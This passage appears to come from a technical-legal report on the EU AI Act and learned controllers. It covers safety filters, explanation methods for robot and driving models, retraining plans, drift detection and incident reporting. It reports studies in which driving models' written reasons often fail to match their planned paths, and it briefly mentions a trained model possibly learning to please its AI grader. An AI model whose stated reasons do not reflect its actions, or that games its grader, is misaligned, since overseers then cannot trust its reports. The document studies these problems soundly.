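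However, the test in Article 6(1b) is whether the failure of the AI system "would endanger health and safety". A network that drives at a person has failed dangerously, even if the filter then prevents the collision. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks and then reduce them. A provider that counted the filter's risk reduction when classifying the network could avoid this process, which is meant to establish whether the reduction works. Selling the network and filter together as one AI system would also weaken the provider's case against high-risk classification, because preventing collisions would then be part of that system's purpose.

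The first reading fits the wording slightly better, because a failure that the safeguard stops endangers no one. But this reading helps the provider only if the safeguard stops every dangerous failure of the network. Agarwal's arm still touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 filtered runs, so a similar arm working near people would remain high-risk. The arm tested by Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues had no violations in 120 filtered runs and would be a better candidate, as long as the assumptions about people's movements hold.

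Under either reading, the provider cannot avoid the obligations for a network that detects people and passes their positions to the filter. If the network fails to detect someone, the filter does not correct the error. The provider therefore has the best chance of avoiding the obligations with a network that only chooses speeds and a filter that has its own sensor and runs on conventional code.

Even then, the classification would depend on the filter staying in place. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a controller trained only with a filter performed markedly worse without it. If a provider loosened or switched off the filter after an update, the network could immediately become high-risk, and it might be less safe than one trained without a filter.

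A conventional interlock can prevent a learned traffic-light controller from giving crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. But the network could still give pedestrians too little time to cross, so it remains a safety component unless the interlock also enforces a minimum crossing time.

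## Methods for explaining a learned controller

Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, even though a safety filter can protect people without anyone knowing why the network chose a particular speed. An investigator or assessor will also often want to know what the network was reacting to. Explanation methods provide this information as a picture, a sentence or a simpler model of the controller.

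A *faithful explanation* reflects what caused the output, and an explanation can convince people without being faithful. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's camera network has learned to slow the vehicle when it detects yellow, because almost everyone in the training images wore a yellow vest. Most supervisors would accept the explanation "it slowed because it saw a person", but a faithful one would mention the colour. The vehicle will also slow for a yellow bin, and it may drive at a visitor in a grey coat. Asking supervisors whether the explanation makes sense will not reveal the error, so the engineer has to put a grey coat on the test dummy and check whether the vehicle still slows.

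### Heat maps

A *heat map* (or saliency map) scores each part of an input by its influence on the network's output, and is usually displayed as a coloured layer over the camera image. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) distinguishes three ways of calculating the scores. Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Propagation methods trace the output back through the network's units. Perturbation methods cover or alter parts of the image and measure how much the output changes, so an assessor can use them without access to the network's internals.

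These methods can give conflicting results even for the six-parameter warehouse network. At a distance of 3.4 m, the network commands 2 m/s, and a tiny change in the distance doesn't affect the speed. A gradient method therefore gives the distance a score of zero, although it is the only input. A perturbation method that replaces the distance with 0 m reduces the speed from 2 m/s to zero, so it attributes the whole speed to the distance. Both results are correct, but a supervisor who sees only the colours can't tell which kind of influence they represent.

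In 2018, researchers began to test heat maps systematically by replacing the network's learned parameters with random numbers and checking whether the map changed. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested then passed fully. Most of the others produced sensible-looking maps even for networks that had learned nothing useful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a minimum that every method should meet, so passing it is not enough on its own. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the task, and presents tasks on which a method that had failed does as well as one that had passed. A failure is therefore less conclusive than it first seemed.

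Heat maps of controllers did not do much better in early tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) changed game situations to test claims that people had based on heat maps of game-playing agents. They concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not confirm them. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), the heat map of one robot-arm controller showed strong attention to a distracting object and that of another showed hardly any, yet the object cut the performance of both by more than 70%.

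A more demanding test hides the supposedly important parts of the image while the robot is working. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, did this with a vision-language-action model in simulation. Their method combines gradients with the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Whenever the robot planned its next movements, the program hid the highest-scoring image patches and the robot acted on the rest. A good heat map should make the robot fail more often than hiding random patches does. The table shows success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the two heat maps:

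| Simulated tasks | Share of image hidden | Random patches | Attention weights only | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World | 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| LIBERO | 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO | 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Both heat maps identify parts of the image that the robot needs. Neither method is better everywhere. The researchers tuned GRAF-VLA with this kind of test but left the attention method at its published settings. They also measured how far hiding the patches changed a single planned movement. By that measure, the attention method also did slightly better on Meta-World, where it had done clearly worse in closed loop. An assessor should therefore ask for the closed-loop result.

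The maps also marked image corners irrelevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues think that the network stores general information about the scene there. If so, the marks are faithful but would only puzzle a supervisor. An assessor who judges maps by appearance could reject a faithful one and accept a misleading one. The checklist in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* makes this mistake easy to make, because it covers whether visualisation tools highlight relevant regions but does not include a test that hides those regions.

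A single heat map also leaves out time. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, divide a successful run into phases, such as reaching and grasping. During a chosen phase they replace one input with an uninformative average, or the instruction with a blank, and let the robot carry on to the end. The importance of input *b* in that phase is

φ(b) = average of [V(S with b) − V(S)]

where S is a set of other inputs left intact and V is the chance that the run succeeds. Averaging over many sets matters because a wrist camera may be vital when the main camera is blank and superfluous otherwise.

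In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another. A provider that tested only the start of a task could therefore wrongly conclude that a camera hardly matters. With four inputs, three phases and the study's 128 random orders, the method takes more than 1,500 runs per task, so it suits assessment in a simulator but cannot help a supervisor during live operation.

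### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For an input x and a network f, the engineer searches for the x′ that

minimises |x′ − x| subject to f(x′) being in the set of outputs of interest

If the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s and its measured distance to a person is 3.4 m, the explanation is "it would have slowed had the person been more than 0.4 m nearer". Anyone can check this by running the network with a distance slightly below 3.0 m, so for a controller with a few measured inputs, the explanation is faithful by construction.

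Counterfactuals are especially useful for investigating incidents. After a collision with the missing echo, the logged 30 m is already evidence of a problem with the sensor, and the counterfactual shows that the network would have slowed the vehicle if the reading had been just over 27 m lower. But the counterfactual covers only one command. Whether the vehicle would have stopped in time also depends on its brakes and on everything that happened afterwards, so the investigator has to simulate those separately.

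For camera images, the smallest change that alters the output is often a faint pattern across many pixels, which is an adversarial example and doesn't help a supervisor understand the controller. The change has to involve something people recognise, such as a pedestrian. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used an image-editing model to remove objects from driving scenes, along with their shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. Otherwise, a network might react to the glow or to a smudge, and the engineer would draw the wrong conclusion about the car's effect.

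### Copying a network into a decision tree

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action: is the person nearer than 3 m, and if so, nearer than 1 m? If a tree behaves like the network, people can read the tree instead. The best-known method for controllers is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed mainly because trees are easier to verify. It works like this:

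1. Train a network by reinforcement learning and keep its estimates of future reward.
2. Let the network control the machine, and record each situation with the action it chose.
3. Give each situation a weight according to how much a wrong action could cost there.
4. Fit a tree to a sample drawn with those weights.
5. Let the tree take control. Record the situations it reaches, label them with the actions the network would have chosen, add them to the data, and return to step 3.
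6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 5 counters the drift that also affects networks trained on human driving, by adding examples from the situations that the copy's own errors lead to. The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the reward from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if it first takes action a. In an empty aisle, the worst choice of speed might reduce the estimated reward from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. Close to a person, the worst choice might reduce it from 100 to 0, so that situation appears in the sample 100 times as often.

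The weights matter because a tree can closely match the network's speeds and still be dangerous, like the network that always commanded slightly too much speed. If the tree's lowest speed is 0.1 m/s instead of zero, a vehicle 1 m from a person will creep to half a metre away in five seconds.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree with 769 nodes (questions and answers together) that matched the network's perfect score. An older copying method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played the test games perfectly, but verification showed that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case correctly. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the corrected version never loses.

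An engineer can find and repair a fault in a decision tree by hand, which is hardly possible in a large network. However, if the tree only describes the network that controls the machine, either may have faults that the other lacks. The provider should then report how often the two disagree, especially when the machine is near people. This problem does not arise if the provider installs the tree as the controller.

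Later work has mostly dealt with VIPER's limits. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that copies perform badly when no tree fits the network well, and trains the controller as a tree from the start. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes trees that people can read and edit like short programs, because a deep VIPER tree is too complex to work through mentally. A deep tree can still help after an incident, because an engineer can list the few questions that led to a particular action.

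### Should the controller be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes uses and build interpretable models instead. An interpretable copy of a network that always agreed with it would make the network unnecessary, while a copy that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models usually perform worse, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities and not raw pixels.

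Bastani and colleagues found that a decision tree with three nodes kept a pole balanced on a cart as well as the network did. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. But that tree had 9,757 nodes, so a provider using it would lose some performance and still have a controller that hardly anyone could read.

The Pong tree also received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, which someone first had to extract from the image. Recent interpretable controllers often use a neural network for this step, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. A warehouse vehicle built this way could have a clear speed rule and still hit someone because the camera network failed to detect them. Because the rule is readable, an investigator could at least establish quickly that perception was at fault.

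Rudin's argument is therefore strong for the part of a controller that turns a few measured quantities into an action. The maker of the warehouse vehicle would struggle to justify using a large network to choose a speed from one distance when a three-line rule does the same. The argument is much weaker for tasks such as handling unfamiliar objects from camera images, where a small readable rule may not exist. A learned network for perception combined with a readable rule for choosing the action seems the best compromise where the task allows it.

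### Reading the network's internal activity

Engineers can also examine the computation inside the network. For example, switching off the second unit of the warehouse network would raise the commanded speed at 5 m from 2 m/s to 4 m/s. An engineer could conclude from this intervention, and not just from an observed pattern, that the unit limits the top speed.

Large networks need more elaborate tools. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something, such as whether a person is visible, from the network's internal numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks those numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can name them. Kim and Park describe recent work that found such features for robot actions and task progress, and in some cases altered them to see how the robot's behavior changed. They object that the features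 do not show when the robot needs each camera or instruction, so their own method re-runs whole tasks.

Intervening on the network is essential because a probe may find information about people that the network holds but never uses when it chooses a speed. *VLA-Trace* (2026) therefore measures how much of the attention behind a robot model's action falls on the relevant objects and the gripper, and also disables connections to see whether behaviour changes.

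Analysis of a network's internals mainly serves the provider, which has full access to them. A notified body may examine the parameters only as a last resort, and a logistics company will normally not see them. Monitors that use internal activity to predict failures are so far the most practical result for live use, although the supervisor receives an alarm without an explanation.

### Reasons in words

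Some vision-language-action models write a reason before they act, for example "slow down for the pedestrian". A supervisor can read these reasons without training, but recent evidence on driving models is mostly discouraging about their use in live oversight.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), driving models trained without written reasoning planned paths almost as well as models trained with it, while models trained without the car's own motion and navigation data planned much worse. The models could therefore plan without the text, but this does not establish whether a model that writes a reason then uses it.

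Manalu and colleagues tested this directly by editing the text in finished models. They had another model rewrite the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved on average. To exclude effects of mere wording, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also compared each original path with the direction in its own text. These are the results on one set of 349 driving events:

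| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Shift after rewriting the decision | Shift after deleting the text | Shift after blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path usually matches its reasoning text, but contradicting the text changes the path less than deleting it does. Most likely, the camera images and driving instructions produce both the text and the path. The content of Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on its path, but the direction stated in the text matches the path no more often than chance. A provider therefore needs to test both whether the text matches the path and whether changing the text changes the path, because passing one test does not imply passing the other.

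The coin-toss result may somewhat understate how well Alpamayo's reasons match its driving, because many of them concern small movements within a lane. A car that nudges right in a left-hand bend still ends up further left. Even so, a passenger who read "nudge left" would have learned almost nothing about where the car was about to go.

When the researchers removed the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because the text was evidently based on the actual scene. But the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre that the new text described.

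In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report an even weaker link for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path stayed the same when they replaced its reasoning with contradictory versions. That test used a single scene, so the average over hundreds of events deserves more weight. They also asked 13 models which objects in a scene would affect the car. The share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the error in the planned paths (−0.1), though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A more informative result is that the model with the most accurate paths came only seventh on the questions, so accurate planning is poor evidence that a model can explain driving.

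Developers can train a model's explanations and actions to be more consistent. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, checked whether the model's description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits the manoeuvre and the justification. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, only 28% of the original model's outputs passed all five checks. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61%, though the paths were about 4% less accurate than after training for accuracy alone.

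These figures come from Google's Gemini model, which also labelled the data for the reward, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation consistent with the path can still be a rationalisation if the network computes the path some other way. They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The consistency-trained model gave a fitting reason and a fitting path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for the other models. This difference is too small to show an improvement, and all the models failed to respond properly to more than 90% of the hazards.

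Robot makers can test a model's stated reasons in a similar way. *Fast ECoT* (2025) interrupts a robot model after each reasoning step and forces it to act at once. If the action is already the same as the final one, the remaining steps made no difference. *Do What You Say* (2025) checks, while the robot is running, whether its actions will lead to the outcome in its written plan. This seems more promising for oversight, because a supervisor cares more about whether the vehicle will slow down than about how the network arrived at "slow down".

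### Do explanations help people?

Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a heat map looks. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can lead people to make worse decisions.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups and tested how well they understood an agent in a strategy game. One group saw no explanation, one saw heat maps, one saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected, and one saw both heat maps and bars. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

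*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated flat prices with the help of a model that was either a black box or fully visible. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. They were also worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. This matters for Article 14 because noticing serious errors is most of an overseer's job.

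Explanations can also increase over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people solve text-based problems with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

None of these experiments involved stopping a moving machine in time, and a supervisor under time pressure may behave differently from someone pricing flats. A provider that relies on explanations for oversight should therefore run its own comparison, in which some supervisors see the explanation during staged failures and others do not. It would need about 120 independent trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85% of failures noticed. It should also count needless stops, because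 an explanation that makes people nervous could increase both the failures they notice and the needless stops they make.

### Matching methods to duties

The international standard for this field is ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification on objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists it as published but lists the European standards on transparency and human oversight as still in development in July 2026. The specification carries no presumption of conformity. Until the European standards arrive, a provider has to justify its choice of method from evidence like this:

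| Method | Duty it suits best | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Assessment: finding suspicious inputs to test | Moderate in simulation, weak as an aid to supervisors |
| Replacing inputs phase by phase | Assessment: finding out which sensors matter when | Moderate, from one controller on 30 simulated tasks |
| Counterfactual | Incident investigation | Strong for a few measured inputs, weak for camera images |
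| Tree copy of a network | Instructions: summarising typical behaviour | Weak unless the provider measures how often tree and network disagree |
| Readable controller | Instructions, investigation and assessment | Strong for a few measured inputs, weak for camera images |
| Internal activity | Assessment by the provider | Early, and convincing only with interventions |
| Reasons in words | Live oversight, if the provider checks them against the actions | Weak: in two of three driving models, the stated direction matched the path about half the time |

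## Learning and updates after the system is sold

A conformity assessment covers the version of a system that the provider submitted. But a provider may retrain a learned controller every month, and some controllers adjust their own parameters during use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on the tacit assumption that a system has clear limits when it enters use and a fairly stable risk profile afterwards. That assumption is safe for a product such as a lift, but not for a network whose parameters change after it enters use.

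Providers would delay fixing known faults if every update needed a new assessment, but without any reassessment the machines in use would soon differ greatly from the ones assessed.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A system that undergoes a *substantial modification* after sale counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Article 3(23), in the European Commission's online edition, defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

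The word "affect" causes most of the difficulty. Retraining nearly always shifts a network's test results a little, so on a literal reading even an update that made the warehouse vehicle stop 2 cm further from people could count as a substantial modification. Recital 128 is even broader because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

Schnurr relates the definition to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and software updates that do not affect compliance can count as maintenance. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's future guidelines should ask whether a change *significantly* affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. This is a sensible reading, because otherwise providers would have to reassess plain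 improvements, but someone still has to decide how much is significant. (Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Companies that update software often would benefit from a narrow definition.)

When a change requires a new assessment, the Blue Guide lets providers reuse tests and documents on aspects the change does not affect. For example, a provider that fits new brakes can keep its documentation on the training data. Providers can reuse less after retraining, because it can change the network's output for any input.

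### Changes declared in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* correspondingly requires a detailed description of "pre-determined changes to the AI system and its performance" and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires signed and dated test reports, including reports on those changes.

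"Pre-determined" presumably refers to the limits and the procedure for learning. If it meant the exact result, the exemption would never apply, because nobody can predict the parameters that a network will have after a year of learning. Schnurr likewise concludes that changes in performance must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers retraining that engineers do in the office and send out as a new version. Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a self-adjusting controller much better than one retrained by engineers. This uncertainty probably matters little, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Still, Schnurr treats routine retraining on fresh data as a borderline case, so a provider would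 be wise to describe it under point 2(f).

### Retraining the warehouse vehicle for a new site

Suppose the provider wants to retrain the warehouse vehicle's network on logs from a second warehouse. The AI Act's exemption does not apply directly to this vehicle, and the Commission does not have to carry Article 43(4) over into machinery law. The Machinery Regulation has a similar definition of substantial modification and its own rules on self-evolving behaviour. This example still uses the AI Act's test, which the maker of a surgical robot or a traffic-light controller would have to apply.

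At the first assessment, the provider could have declared this plan:

- Data: logs from the same model of sensor, recorded in warehouses with dry, level concrete floors.
- Limits: the network keeps its six-parameter design and never commands more than 2 m/s at any reading from 0 to 30 m.
- Tests: each new version must pass the stopping-distance proof and complete 3,000 hardware approaches without a failure.
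- Release: three vehicles use the new version for two weeks before the others receive it, and every vehicle keeps a copy of the old one.

The second item limits the output because limiting the parameters would not be enough. If retraining changed the last parameter by only 5%, from −1 to −0.95, the network would still command 2 m/s at a distance of 3 m. But it would command 3.35 m/s at 30 m, which is also the distance the sensor reports when it loses the echo.

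| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the second warehouse's logs, with all tests passed | Covered by the plan |
| The same retraining, but one hardware approach fails | Not covered, so the provider cannot release this version under the plan |
| The new site has a wet loading bay | New assessment, because the vehicle brakes less well there |
| The top speed rises to 2.5 m/s | New assessment, unless the provider assessed that speed at the start |
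| A camera replaces the distance sensor | New assessment, because the old evidence concerns another sensor |
| The vehicle moves to a shop with customers and children | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

Changing a system's settings can matter as much as changing its code. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's menu to adjust the scoring weights of a recruitment program. This changes the program's risks, even though its code and training data stay the same. The provider of the vehicle should therefore assess the whole range of speeds that a supervisor can select.

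Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad plan takes more work at the start but means fewer assessments later. A plan that permitted retraining on any data "as long as the tests pass" would be too broad, because it would be only as good as the tests, and 3,000 successful approaches cannot rule out a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000.

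If a city retrains its traffic-light controller and the change is substantial, the city becomes the provider and must arrange the new assessment. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A city that only wanted to shorten rush-hour queues may not expect these duties, so the purchase contract should state who may retrain the controller and within what limits.

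### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already authorises AI devices with a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave it express power to approve such plans in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should contain a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

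Annex IV requires much the same content, so the maker of a surgical robot could probably use one plan as the basis for both markets. The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. In the EU, a notified body would review it for most surgical robots, but the maker of a traffic-light controller assesses its own system and so approves its own plan. If that plan allows too much change, the problem might go unnoticed until an authority asks for the file.

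The American plans also show why the EU needs worked examples. Schnurr recommends listing changes that do and do not count as substantial, and notes that EU guidance on medical software already has such examples and a flowchart. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act.

### Controllers that choose their own data

A retraining plan also has to include measures against the feedback loops covered by Article 15(4), in which a controller's actions distort the data it later learns from.

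The vehicle that avoids an aisle after meeting a crowd there might, for example, choose between two aisles by estimating the travel time for each. After every trip, it averages the old estimate for that aisle with the new result. Aisle A normally takes 60 seconds and aisle B takes 70. One day a crowd blocks aisle A and the trip takes 200 seconds, so the estimate for aisle A rises to 130. From then on the vehicle always chooses aisle B, so the estimate for aisle A stays at 130 seconds long after the crowd has gone.

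The usual remedy is *exploration*. If the vehicle makes 100 trips a day, 5 of them, chosen at random, could go through aisle A even though the controller would avoid it. Three normal trips there would lower the estimate to 95, 78 and then 69 seconds, and the vehicle would return to using aisle A within a day. The provider should keep some of these trips out of the training data and use them for testing, because they were chosen at random and not by the controller. The vehicle can safely try different routes but not different distances from people, so a safety filter should remain active throughout.

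Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose the provider retrains the network every month on the speeds that the vehicle itself drove, and each version drives 2% faster than the one before. After 14 rounds the top speed is 2.64 m/s, and the vehicle can still stop in time from a measured distance of 3 m. After 15 rounds the top speed is 2.69 m/s, and the vehicle needs 2.35 m to stop but has only 2.3 m. An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen a 2% increase each time, which would have looked harmless.

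The provider can prevent this with *frozen reference tests*, which stay unchanged from the first version onwards and never enter the training data. Limits on updates should also refer to the first version. In this example, the plan's fixed limit of 2 m/s would have stopped the first update.

If a fault appears after release, the provider can *roll back* to the earlier version. This is quick and fairly safe legally, because the provider has already assessed that version, but it works only if the update caused the fault. For example, rolling back would not fix poor braking on a wet floor if the earlier network had the same problem.

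### Does retraining preserve safety?

Training on new data can erase what a network learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. If nobody in the second warehouse's logs comes closer than 2 m, training on those logs won't correct a large network that starts to behave differently when someone is 1 m away. Similarly, further training on harmless text can weaken a language model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. Developers usually mix old data with the new, which reduces forgetting but does not guarantee that the network keeps a particular safety property.

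Improvement in one respect is also poor evidence of improvement in another. Foutter and colleagues made a driving model's reasons and actions more consistent, but the model still mishandled most hazards. An average can also stay the same while new failures appear, as happened in the simulated kitchen tests. A provider should therefore run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and examine every case where only the new one fails.

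A separate safety filter with its own sensor is more reliable, because the proof about the filter still holds after any retraining of the network. The provider could then declare much broader changes to the network in advance and treat any change to the filter as a reason for a new assessment. This does not work if the filter relies on a perception network that the provider also retrains.

### Monitoring and drift detection

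Operating conditions can change even if the controller stays the same. *Article 72*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The purpose is to let providers evaluate whether the system still complies.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The original Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for detailed rules and a template. The European Parliament and Council replaced these with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. If they arrive on that date, makers of traffic-light controllers will have three months to use them before their requirements start to apply.

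For the warehouse vehicle, the log should show whether the assumptions behind the original evidence still hold:

- The versions of the controller and the safety filter.
- The measured distance, the commanded speed and the actual speed.
- The braking achieved at each stop, which reveals worn brakes and wet floors.
- Every lost echo and every intervention by the filter.
- Every stop by a member of staff, with the reason.

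The logistics company holds much of this data, so the provider needs a contract that gives it access. The log also needs to include an independent measurement. A sensor that reads 2 cm too far will report normal distances while the vehicle stops 2 cm too close, and only a second sensor can reveal the error.

A *drift detector* is a program that compares a system's recent inputs, commands or outcomes with those from a period when the system worked well. Changes in inputs are quick to detect but often harmless, while changes in outcomes such as near-collisions matter more but take longer to detect because such outcomes are rare.

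Suppose the vehicle compares its distance sensor with a laser scanner 25 times a day. On a healthy vehicle the difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The daily average then has a standard deviation of 5/√25, or 1 cm. Dust now makes the distance sensor read 2 cm too far. If the daily averages are independent and follow a normal distribution, the provider has these options:

| Alarm when the daily average exceeds | False alarms per vehicle | False alarms in a fleet of 200 | Average time to detect the dust |
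|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | One in 44 days | 4 or 5 a day | 2 days |
| 3 cm | One in 2 years | One every 4 days | 6 days |
| 4 cm | One in 86 years | One every 5 months | 44 days |

A detector that adds up small deviations does better. With the method known as CUSUM (cumulative sum), the program keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it each day with the new average difference *x*, in centimetres:

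S = max(0, S + x − 1)

If the alarm goes off when S exceeds 2.5, a healthy vehicle still has a false alarm only about once every two years, but the program detects the dust after roughly three days instead of six. In practice false alarms will be more frequent, because all the readings on a cold day may be off in the same direction. The provider should set the threshold using data from healthy vehicles in real warehouses.

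The acceptable delay depends on the safety margin. The stopping-distance proof allows errors of up to 20 cm, so an extra 2 cm of error is tolerable for a few days. A lost echo can cause a collision within seconds, so a daily average does not protect against it.

The provider also has to watch for changes in other systems. Under Recital 155, monitoring should include an analysis of interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds after the operation. A planned update to the first program improves its estimates for elderly patients. The second program now receives estimates unlike those in its own tests, so its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the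 second may learn of the problem only through monitoring.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for infrastructure disruption. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

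Medical-device law already has a procedure for reporting injuries caused by surgical robots, so Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

To find the cause in time, engineers have to replay the incident using the logged inputs and the exact versions of the network and filter. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An automatic overnight update could overwrite the network that was running when the vehicle hit someone, so the update software must be able to block updates to that vehicle and preserve its logs.

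A near-miss is usually not a serious incident, so if the sensor loses the echo and a worker jumps aside unhurt, Article 73 requires no report. The provider should still analyse the event under Article 72 as carefully as a collision, because the fault is the same.

After a collision, the provider will want to correct the rest of the fleet quickly. If the collision revealed a hazard that the change plan did not cover, retraining the network may be a substantial modification and require a new assessment first. A provider can prepare by including an emergency speed limit of, say, 0.5 m/s in the original plan, so that the vehicles can keep working in the meantime.

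## Technical rules for aircraft, road vehicles and machines

Drones, driverless shuttles and warehouse vehicles are Section B products, so the AI Act's technical requirements apply to them only through aviation, vehicle and machinery law. These laws also have, or will soon have, their own rules on automation, some of which require more than the AI Act does.

### Aircraft: learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the technical specifications that support EU aviation law. Since July 2026, that law has obliged the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account in new aviation rules. EASA had already published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents the draft as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

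The draft covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that chooses and carries out actions while a person oversees it and can override it (Level 2). The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will link the general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. In the meantime, EASA attaches special conditions to individual projects, based on its concept papers. The second issue of these papers, from March 2024, explains the method in detail.

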